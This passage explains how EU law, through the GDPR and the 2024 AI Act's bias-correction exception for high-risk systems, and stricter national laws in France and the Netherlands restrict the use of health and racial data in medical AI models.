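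The European Union regulates the data more directly. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process data on health and on racial or ethnic origin only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent or the provision of healthcare. Age and sex do not have this special protection. The AI Act of 2024 added an exception for developers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. They may process specially protected data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. This exception covers testing and correcting a model, and does not by itself allow a hospital to use a patient's race to predict her risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception and delaying the rules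 for high-risk systems, so these rules may have changed.

National law can be stricter. Ladin and colleagues note that France and the Netherlands have laws against collecting data on race or ethnicity. These laws are consistent with anticlassification, but they make it hard for developers to check whether a model is calibrated for each racial group or whether omitting race has made anyone's predictions worse.
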